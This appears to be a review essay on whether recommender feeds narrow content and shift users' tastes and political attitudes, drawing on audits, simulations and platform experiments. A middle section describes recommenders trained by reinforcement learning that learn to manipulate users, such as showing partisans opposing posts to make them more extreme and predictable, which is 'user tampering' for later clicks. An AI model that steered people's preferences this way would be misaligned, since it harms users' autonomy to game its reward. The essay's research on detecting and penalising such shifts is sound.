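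People use a feed for a limited time, so the speed of the process matters more than its eventual end state. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, more accurate recommenders degenerated faster because they found the user's favourites sooner and kept showing them. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items. The next section covers whether real tastes change in this way.

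### Narrower than what?

Researchers often measure the variety of a feed by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feed in each category. In the two-topic example, entropy is 1 when the mix is even, 0.53 after ten rounds, and zero if only one topic is left. But entropy doesn't measure how similar the categories are. A feed divided evenly between two flat-earth channels has the same entropy as one divided evenly between cooking and physics. To account for similarity, researchers can describe each item as a list of numbers and calculate the average distance between pairs.

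Studies of political news more often use the share of content from like-minded sources, or a segregation index. The index is 0 if liberals and conservatives visit all the same outlets and 1 if they have none in common. These measures can give a different result from entropy, because a person whose friends are all liberals may still see posts about fifty subjects.

Measures of narrowing need a baseline. *PersonaAct* (2026) found that the variety of categories fell as simulated users kept watching videos on Bilibili, a Chinese platform. But the accounts were new, and almost any personalisation would narrow a feed that begins with something for everybody. Comparing a feed with a random selection has the same weakness, because people's own choices, such as the library books they pick, are also narrower than a random selection. A chronological feed is a better baseline for the effect of ranking,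 though it takes the followed accounts as given. Comparing a feed with what people choose for themselves tests whether the platform narrows what they see more than they would.

Barlacchi and colleagues' study shows how much the comparison matters. Using the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, they simulated two years of further choices, retraining eight recommenders every month. The simulated users took anywhere from none to all of their choices from the recommendations. The researchers measured how unevenly each person's consumption was spread over the items that person had tried.

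Individual users' consumption became steadily less varied over time. But this happened at a similar rate when they ignored the recommendations completely, probably because the model makes people return to popular items and to things they have bought before. After two years, users who relied fully on recommendations generally had more varied consumption than those who ignored them, with a slight difference on Amazon and a clear one on Last.fm.

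Barlacchi and colleagues seem too harsh in calling this gain in diversity illusory. Their reason is that variety was falling over time for everyone, but a recommender's effect should be judged against people who didn't use it, and that comparison favours the recommender here. Some of the gain on Last.fm was modest, though, since with one recommender people mainly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

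The simulated Amazon customers also became more alike. With three of the recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled when customers went from ignoring the recommendations to relying on them fully. These recommenders sent everyone towards the same popular products, rather than separating people as a filter bubble is supposed to do.

### Automated viewers on TikTok

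Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) observed the feedback loop on a real platform in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They used a sock-puppet audit, in which automated accounts imitate users and record what the platform recommends. Their 68 accounts connected through US servers, watched videos for up to about an hour a day over nine or 15 days, and were shown more than 80,000 different videos.

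Each account had an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. All but four took one side. The researchers first made the accounts search for matching videos and watch 25 or more of them. A language model then judged each video in the For You feed, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that matched its interest and skipped the rest after a second or two. The one-sided accounts also responded to cooking videos, as an uncontroversial comparison.

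The feeds narrowed quickly but not completely. For accounts that had searched for both cooking and a divisive topic, videos on those two subjects soon made up about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of them were about cooking. For accounts that had searched only for politics, videos about politics and cooking together reached 60% to 80% of the feed. About 10% to 20% of the videos TikTok showed them were still outside their interests, and this share rose during two bursts of exploration.

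These accounts were far more narrowly focused than the user in the two-topic example. They responded to everything that matched and nothing else, however much of it they were shown, so the ceiling of about 80% probably reflects TikTok's own exploration. As Pecher and colleagues acknowledge, TikTok may explore more with new accounts, so established users may see less variety.

The feedback loop narrowed many of these feeds towards cooking rather than the divisive topic. Eight accounts searched only for videos about climate change, but TikTok showed them just six in total over 15 days, while cooking took over their feeds. The equivalent totals were 126 for vaccines, 735 for the flat-earth theory and 5,117 for US politics, the only topic that cooking did not displace. The popularity of cooking may explain part of this, but vaccines and US politics have similarly popular hashtags, so TikTok may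 also treat topics prone to misinformation differently.

Political accounts that responded to only one side mostly saw that side. The four that responded to both sides got a feed tilted heavily to the left, and the tilt grew slightly. This resembles the lopsided feed of a user with no preference, but four accounts is a very small sample, and the news at the time may have caused the tilt. The audit also had no baseline outside TikTok's ranking, so it shows how fast the feed responds to a user but not whether people with these interests would have found more variety by themselves.

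### Followed accounts on Twitter

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological baseline during the 2022 US midterm elections. They created 20 automated accounts, each following one Senate candidate, and had them follow more people twice a day. Half of the accounts chose from people retweeted by those they already followed, and half chose from Twitter's own suggestions. Twitter restricted two accounts. The other 18 collected the first 50 posts in each feed every morning and evening for just over three weeks.

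The researchers scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right), based on whom that author retweeted. Ranking moved the average score 0.12 to the right. Following a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved it by 1.54, about 13 times as much. For accounts with left-leaning networks, ranking shifted the feed towards the centre, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. It moved the feeds of neutral and right-leaning accounts further right.

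The accounts in Duskin and colleagues' experiment never liked, shared or replied to anything, so Twitter had no engagement to feed back into their recommendations. The researchers chose this design partly to isolate the effect of whom the accounts followed and partly to avoid spreading election rumours. The study is good evidence about ranking before engagement influences it, and about how strongly the accounts a person follows determine what they see, but it can't support the researchers' broader claim that their results rebut the filter bubble hypothesis.

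Recommendations influenced even the choice of accounts, since half the networks grew from Twitter's suggestions. But these suggestions may have widened the networks. In an earlier audit, the same team found that following Twitter's suggestions produced less politically uniform networks than following people whom existing contacts had retweeted.

### Do people narrow their own feeds?

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), a study from inside Facebook, is a major source of the objection that people narrow their own feeds more than ranking does. It analysed how 10.1 million American users encountered news that cut across ideological lines. According to Facebook (2015), such stories made up 29.5% of the hard news that people's friends shared, 28.5% of what appeared in their feeds and 24.9% of what they clicked on. The share therefore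 fell by one percentage point through ranking and by another 3.6 through users' choices of what to click. A second summary by Facebook (2015) puts the share in feeds at 28.9%, which would make the effect of ranking even smaller.

People on both sides cite this study. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* even cites it as evidence that the filter bubble hypothesis has held up well, because the study found that ranking had some effect. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing, one of the study's authors, accepted the important criticism that its contrast between choices and algorithms had ignored Facebook's friend recommendations and the influence of its interface on what people do.

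*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison for 208 million American users around the 2020 election. It measured ideological segregation in the news that people could have seen from their friends, pages and groups, then in the news their feeds showed, and then in the news they engaged with. Segregation was high and rose at each step. The study also found a large body of news that only conservatives consumed, with no equivalent among liberals.

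Messing objected that ranking appeared to increase segregation only when each website was treated as a single source, which puts far-left and far-right YouTube links in the same mixed category. In the letters published as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), he pointed out that when the researchers scored each web page separately, ranking made no meaningful difference to segregation overall. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average hid opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in links shared by friends and Facebook pages, and greatly reduced it in links from groups. Messing accepted that the patterns differed but thought the increases were slight. The data for individual web pages therefore do not show that ranking narrowed political news for Facebook users as a whole, though it may have done so for people who see little from groups.

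The typical Facebook feed favoured like-minded sources but also included opposing ones. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

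Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment that cut like-minded content by about a third in some users' feeds. Politically neutral sources filled most of the gap, and people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. This supports the objection, since people's own behaviour partly offset the change.

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, tested the role of clicks more directly. They trained a language model on experts' ratings to score the political slant of about a million articles from 2019, then compared the articles Republicans and Democrats clicked on through Facebook. The gap in slant was almost as large as the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News one. But 83% of that gap already existed in the articles their feeds showed them,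 so choosing what to click added relatively little.

However, a feed can be slanted even when its ranking is not. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that if feeds had reflected only what friends shared, the gap in what people saw would still have been at least 60% as large. On that rough calculation, followed pages, groups and ranking together account for at most a third of the gap in clicks. People also choose news by ideology without a feed. In a separate set of browsing records, news reading that began on social media was only slightly more polarised than reading that began on a news outlet's homepage. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, which combined browsing records with surveys in Europe and the United States, found that people selected news by ideology much more when it was political, especially on longer visits.

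The objection is therefore largely right about political news on Facebook and Twitter, if "choices" means mainly whom people befriend and follow, not which links they click. It is much weaker for a feed of strangers' videos, where the remaining choices are mostly the views, likes and skips that drive the feedback loop.

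## How a recommender can change the preferences it serves

A feedback loop can narrow a feed while the user's tastes stay the same. But if recommendations can also change those tastes, a platform can get more clicks either by finding things the user already likes or by making the user like things that are easier to supply. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that systems built to maximise clicks in the long run will do the second. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that they will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable", and adds that this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism in many countries.

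Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* argues that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on, so a system can increase its clicks by making users more extreme. The system can do this without understanding politics if it tries different recommendations and repeats whatever leads to more clicks later.

### A two-step example

Suppose a system shows a user one post today and one tomorrow. The user will click on a moderate post with probability 0.5 on either day. They will click on a provocative post today with probability only 0.4, but seeing it changes them, so they will click on another tomorrow with probability 0.8.

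| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate posts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Provocative posts | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that maximises today's clicks picks the moderate post. Tomorrow the user is unchanged, so it picks a moderate post again. A system that maximises the two-day total picks the provocative post, which loses 0.1 of a click today but gains 0.3 tomorrow. The total reflects the change in the user only as extra clicks.

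*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change its users' preferences but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so the gains from it might be indistinguishable from noise or tiny compared with the gains from serving existing tastes.

Suppose the provocative post in the example changes only some users, and the system returns to moderate posts for everyone else. Over two days, the provocative post is worth showing if it changes more than a third of users. Over ten days, if the change lasts, it needs to change only about one in 27. A long horizon can therefore make even weak persuasion worthwhile. But the system has to discover this from its data, and a small gain that arrives days later is hard to distinguish from chance.

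The same post points out that a recommendation can also increase clicks by giving people information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch its next ten videos because it offers what they had always wanted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves, people can also click more on something without wanting it more. A rise in the click rate from 0.4 to 0.8 is therefore not enough to show that preferences have shifted.

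### Systems that plan ahead

Systems trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximises total reward over a series of actions, are the most likely to find the two-day strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that major platforms, including Facebook, had begun to use this method. They call it "user tampering" when a system changes people's opinions or preferences to increase later engagement.

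Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish a system that could learn to tamper with users' preferences from one that does. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence the user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This separates a system that shows extreme posts because the user already likes them from one that shows them because they change the user's preferences. Researchers can simulate that alternative world, but nobody can observe it for a real platform.

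Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.1 chance of clicking on the others. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. They based this assumption on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

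The system learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session. For most of the second quarter, it showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whose preferences it could not usefully change, it mostly recommended what that user already liked.

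A much simpler method earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a harmless alternative was nearly as good. It is also somewhat reassuring, since a company in that position could give up tampering without losing much reward. But the simulation had only three sources and 30 posts, so it is weak evidence of how much a real platform would lose.

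### How a short-sighted system can acquire a longer horizon

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the precaution of rewarding a recommender only for the next click can fail. The paper calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough training, and pursued if it actually does so. In the two-day example, the incentive to show the provocative post is present whether the system counts both days' clicks or only today's, but it stays hidden if the system counts only today's.

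Engineers can accidentally reveal such an incentive by adding a second layer of optimisation. Krueger and colleagues used a method that trains many versions of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each version may be trained only to maximise its immediate reward, but selection favours versions whose earlier actions raise their later rewards.

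They tested this with a simple game in which a system either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's score but takes a full point off the next. A system that counts only the current round should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. When the researchers added the selection process, large populations often learned to cooperate. Cooperation in the game represents any sacrifice of present reward for future reward, which could include changing a user's tastes.

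Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with 20 versions. Selection made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, often until only one type was left. A platform can also make its audience predictable by driving away the people it predicts badly, without changing anyone's mind. The simulation assumed that showing an article increases interest in its topic, so it tested whether selection makes people's interests shift more, not whether they shift at all.

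The researchers also tried rotating the versions among different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

A company might create a similar second layer without using this method. If its engineers test several short-sighted rankers for a month and keep the one that brings people back most often, they are selecting for long-run effects. It is unknown whether ordinary product testing selects strongly enough to matter. In the game, the problem was worse when there were more versions and selection happened more often.

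### Shifts that nobody planned

A recommender can change people even if neither it nor the company gains from doing so. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, p, and an item's features as another list, q. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives p · q, the user's liking for the item, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the user's preferences become:

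new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to its original length

The number η measures how impressionable the user is. The user's preferences move towards the item if they like it and away from it if they dislike it.

If η is 0.1 and the user's initial liking for an item is 0.5, repeatedly recommending that item, or others just like it, raises the liking to 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. To cause this shift, the platform only has to keep recommending something the user mildly likes. It doesn't need to plan the shift or find the user's favourite item.

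In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook model a platform that updates its estimate of the user after every reaction. They assume that people's preferences drift slightly in the direction of their existing likes and dislikes, and that the drift is weaker once opinions are firm. They prove that, under mild conditions, the process is in balance only when the user has no leanings at all, and that any slight leaning upsets this balance. So a small initial interest in some kind of problematic video can keep growing even if such videos are rare on the platform.

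Unplanned shifts of this kind generally move people further in a direction they already lean. A system that plans ahead could instead steer them towards whatever tastes produce the most engagement, including ones they would not otherwise have developed.

These conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about psychology. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, which would counteract the drift. They propose recommending a mixture of items whose effects on a user's preferences roughly cancel out, and prove that this can keep those preferences close to where they began if the catalogue is varied enough.

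Penalising harmful content may have no effect on what a system recommends if the system ignores how users' preferences change, according to *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024).

### Safe shifts

If almost any recommender changes its users to some extent, a platform needs a way to decide which changes deserve concern. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this before a new system goes live.

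Their model also measures engagement as the dot product of a user's preferences and an item's features, u · x. A user sees a short list of items and tends to choose the more engaging ones. The user's preferences are part of a hidden internal state, which in the simulation also includes expectations about what the feed will offer next. The platform has records only of the lists it showed and the choices people made. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to infer people's preferences and predict how those preferences would change under a different recommender.

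The researchers do not try to define a harmful change. They specify some "safe shifts" that they have no particular reason to distrust, and flag large departures from them. One baseline assumes that the user's initial preferences stay the same. The other uses the preferences the person would develop if they received random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. They measure the distance from a baseline like this:

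distance = Σ (x · u − x · u_safe)

The sum covers the items the user chooses over time, averaged over the choices they might make. u is the preferences the user has developed under the recommender, and u_safe is the preferences they would have under the baseline. A chosen video with an engagement value of 0.9 under u and 0.2 under u_safe adds 0.7 to the distance. A large distance means the user finds the feed engaging mainly because their preferences have changed.

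To discourage such changes, Carroll and colleagues replace the usual engagement target with a penalised objective:

score = x · u + ν₁(x · u_initial) + ν₂(x · u_random)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the two baselines count, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. An item scores well if it would engage the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations.

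The researchers tested this on simulated users, who gradually adopted the tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a system could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives the average totals for three of the systems.

| Measure | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learner | Penalised reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
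| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Engagement under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Engagement under preferences formed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| **Sum** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **16.05** |

The ordinary reinforcement learner got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, but the items it led people to choose were worth nothing to them when judged by their original tastes. On the combined score, the reinforcement learner did 35% worse than the short-sighted system, and the short-sighted system did 40% worse than the penalised one.

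The penalised system scored higher partly because the researchers trained it on the same sum they used to judge it. It got 30% less engagement than the ordinary reinforcement learner. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it significant.

A real platform would not know its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained systems on the neural network's predictions. The penalised system still had a much higher true score, 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A platform using this method might correctly identify the safer of two systems and still underestimate how much the other one changes people.

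The baselines are also debatable. People without a recommender would not choose videos at random, and the penalty would discourage some welcome changes, such as a user discovering jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless systems. A measure of distance cannot settle whether a given shift wrongs the user, because that is a question about autonomy.

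### More extreme clicks without changed tastes

People's clicks can become more extreme even if nobody's preferences change. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, model a list of ten news articles ordered by popularity. Each article and reader has a political position from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). A reader's chance of clicking on an article depends on the article's place in the list and on how much people with the reader's position tend to click on articles with that slant. These tendencies stay fixed.

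A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. The platform keeps separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. A reader's actions count fully in their own group's ranking but are multiplied by 1 − λ in the other two. If λ is 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and if λ is 1, each group's ranking depends only on that group's actions.

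The researchers estimated how people behave from data on 432 Americans. An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked than the one just below it, other things being equal. People tended to choose articles that matched their politics. People at the political extremes liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, while everyone else liked or shared 30% to 40%. In simulations based on these figures, clicks became more extreme and more divided as either η or λ increased, and personalisation generally had the stronger effect.

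A second experiment tested the loop on 1,534 people, who chose articles about gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Some saw a shared ranking based only on clicks (λ = 0, η = 0). Others saw a ranking personalised for their group, in which a like or share counted heavily (λ = 1, η = 100). With the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning people clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, and on centrist articles 15% to 20% less often. Centrists' behaviour did not change significantly.

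D'Ignazi and colleagues explain this by saying that people with extreme views are more active. Their likes push extreme articles up the list, where more moderate people on the same side see and click on them. Each participant chose only one article on each topic, so a gradual change in taste can't explain the result. On a real platform, the same pattern could easily look as if the feed had made users more extreme.

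The η setting of 100 was very high. It made a click followed by a like count 101 times as much as a click alone, whereas X's August 2026 weights gave a predicted reply 12.5 times the weight of a predicted click. The experiment also changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. The researchers acknowledge that people choosing articles for a study may behave differently from people scrolling through a feed.

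### Tests on real platforms

Researchers have run large experiments on real recommenders, but these have not isolated a change in what users want. In one that accompanied Kalimeris and colleagues' model, researchers reduced recommendations of borderline nudity to users of a large video service who had consistently seen a lot of it (Facebook, 2021). Overall engagement rose by 2%, so the old recommendations were not the best way to keep these people engaged. One explanation is that the system had overestimated their interest in such videos. This result can't establish whether the earlier recommendations had increased that interest, or whether the change reduced it.

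*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign inadvertently made the service more engaging, and engagement was still higher after it ended. The researchers attribute this mainly to the recommender, which learned from people's reactions to the campaign and then changed their feeds, rather than to a lasting shift in preferences. Their evidence is which categories gained space in the feed and how often people responded to them. They also suggest that such campaigns could help platforms find preferences that users already have.

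A user's behaviour can stay changed after an intervention ends even if their preferences have not changed, because the platform still uses what it learned about them. To test whether preferences changed, researchers would have to give both experimental groups the same recommendations afterwards and check whether their choices still differed. Even then, they would have to rule out that one group had only learned about something it already wanted.

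Platforms can run tests on this scale. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix took eight groups of about a million users each and showed each group more of a particular category, such as films or unscripted programmes. The purpose was to measure how recommendations affect what people watch, not whether their tastes had changed by the end.

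Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, explain that a full test of the feedback loop would have to measure what people engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think, and establish how each affects the next. They found some evidence for every link, but the effects were often small, and the studies measured things too differently for their results to be combined into evidence of a complete loop.

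One proposal for studying a video platform suspected of promoting violent extremism describes three experiments on real users. Researchers would rate how extreme each video is, record which recommended videos people watch for at least two minutes, and use a survey to measure sympathy for political violence. In one experiment, a browser extension would engage with extreme videos in the background so that researchers could see how the recommendations changed. No platform has published a test of the complete loop between recommendations and user preferences.

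Stray and colleagues suggest that opinions may change only after long exposure to the same themes, so a short test could miss the effect even if it were well run. An average could also hide a large influence on a few people.

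## What feed ranking does to political attitudes and to views of other people

Ranking's effect on attitudes is easier to test than its effect on tastes. Researchers can change the ranking for some users, chosen at random, leave it unchanged for the rest, and survey everyone afterwards. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in ranking caused the difference. The largest such experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election, and attitudes hardly changed. A 2023 experiment on X did change attitudes, but only among people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one.

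### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta ran the 2020 experiments with outside academics, who took no money from the company and had the final say over the papers. It recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of their feeds. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), 193,880 Facebook users agreed to take part, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Participants spent much more time on Facebook than the average user, so the researchers weighted the results to represent users in general.

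Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some volunteers a chronological feed from late September to late December (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the number of volunteers at around 40,000. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from sources that Meta classed as untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over policy or political knowledge.

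The same team also removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Removing reshares also reduced people's knowledge of the news, probably because friends' reshares had also included reliable reporting. Polarisation again stayed the same, and Iyer reports no detectable change in support for political violence.

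The experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content gave the most precise result. It involved 23,377 people, who did not know which group they were in. For those with the altered feed, content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what they saw to 36.2%. The researchers compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's political views were, and belief in false claims. They found no effect on any measure and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also looked for effects on particular kinds of people, such as those with strong political views or little political knowledge. None of these 272 comparisons was statistically significant.

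Another paper from the project appeared in July 2026. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, describes it in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For half of nearly 16,000 users, the researchers removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. They tracked ten outcomes on each platform, and none changed. But on Facebook, this removed only about three of the 250 posts a person saw each day.

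The average user also saw little of this material to begin with. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. Among the most exposed 2.5% of users, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content that came from pages and groups. The heaviest consumers did not change their views either, but the estimates for them are less precise.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, concluded that ranking feeds differently for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes. They added, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, that they did not know why. The experiments may have been too short, for example, or people may already have used the platforms for too long. People also get political information from television, friends and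 family, and politics made up a small part of their feeds.

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content, not an increase. They warn that an increase might polarise people more than an equal decrease would reduce polarisation. Their experiment also couldn't detect any effects Facebook had already had on its users in earlier years.

### The emergency measures

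The chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's ranking at the time as its comparison, and that ranking was not in its normal state. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes, known as "break glass" measures, many meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election.

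The objection applies most directly to the finding that Facebook's ranking reduced people's exposure to untrustworthy sources. In the experiment, content from these sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed's share would have been 0.591/0.76, or 78%, of the chronological feed's. On this rough calculation, ordinary ranking still reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%.

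The true correction could be smaller, because the measures did not cover the whole experiment. It could also be larger if false claims about the election were surging when Meta acted, as Bagchi and colleagues point out. The public knows too little about the measures to settle this. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, writes that a leaked congressional memo, which he helped write, describes only 12 of the 63. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Meta's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. Meta withdrew several of the measures on 30 November or in early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

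The consequences for attitudes are harder to calculate. If Meta made its ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment would tend to underestimate the effects of ordinary ranking. Guess and colleagues stand by their results, according to Jackson, and had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The study is still good evidence that replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one in late 2020 had little effect on political attitudes within three months. It is weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month, and weaker still about the feeds of videos from strangers that Meta has since built.

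The dispute also exposed a problem with research that depends on a company's cooperation. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, judged the studies rigorous but said, as Iyer reports, that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Researchers announce their plans in advance so that they can't adjust them to suit the results, but a platform can change its ranking during a study without telling anyone.

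### Switching X's ranking on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided this dependence by using the choice X already offered its users in 2023 between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, surveyed them, and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

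Before the study, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of switching the ranking on among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
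|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (the table differs slightly because of rounding). Switching it off had no comparable effect on either.

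The individual estimates are imprecise. For policy priorities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be tiny or fairly large. An index combining all the questions about policy and current news gives a firmer result. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on this index. That is below the 0.2 SD that researchers conventionally call small, though it came from seven weeks of using one app.

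Neither experiment changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation). The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to be sure of that difference, but it fits a common pattern in which people accept arguments from their own side more readily.

The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The share of posts from news organisations differed much more, at 11.3% in the ranked feeds and 26.7% in the chronological ones, while political activists had a somewhat larger share in the ranked feeds. Posts in the ranked feeds also had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the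 chronological feeds.

It isn't clear how much of this conservative tilt came from engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that X promoted whatever attracted attention, and that conservative posts attracted more of it in this period. Gauthier and colleagues say a platform owner's preferences may also be an influence. They cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the only explanation. In a period when left-wing posts were more engaging, the same kind of ranking might move people the other way.

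### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts by activists they have never heard of, and some users start following those activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Someone who switches off the ranked feed after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to.

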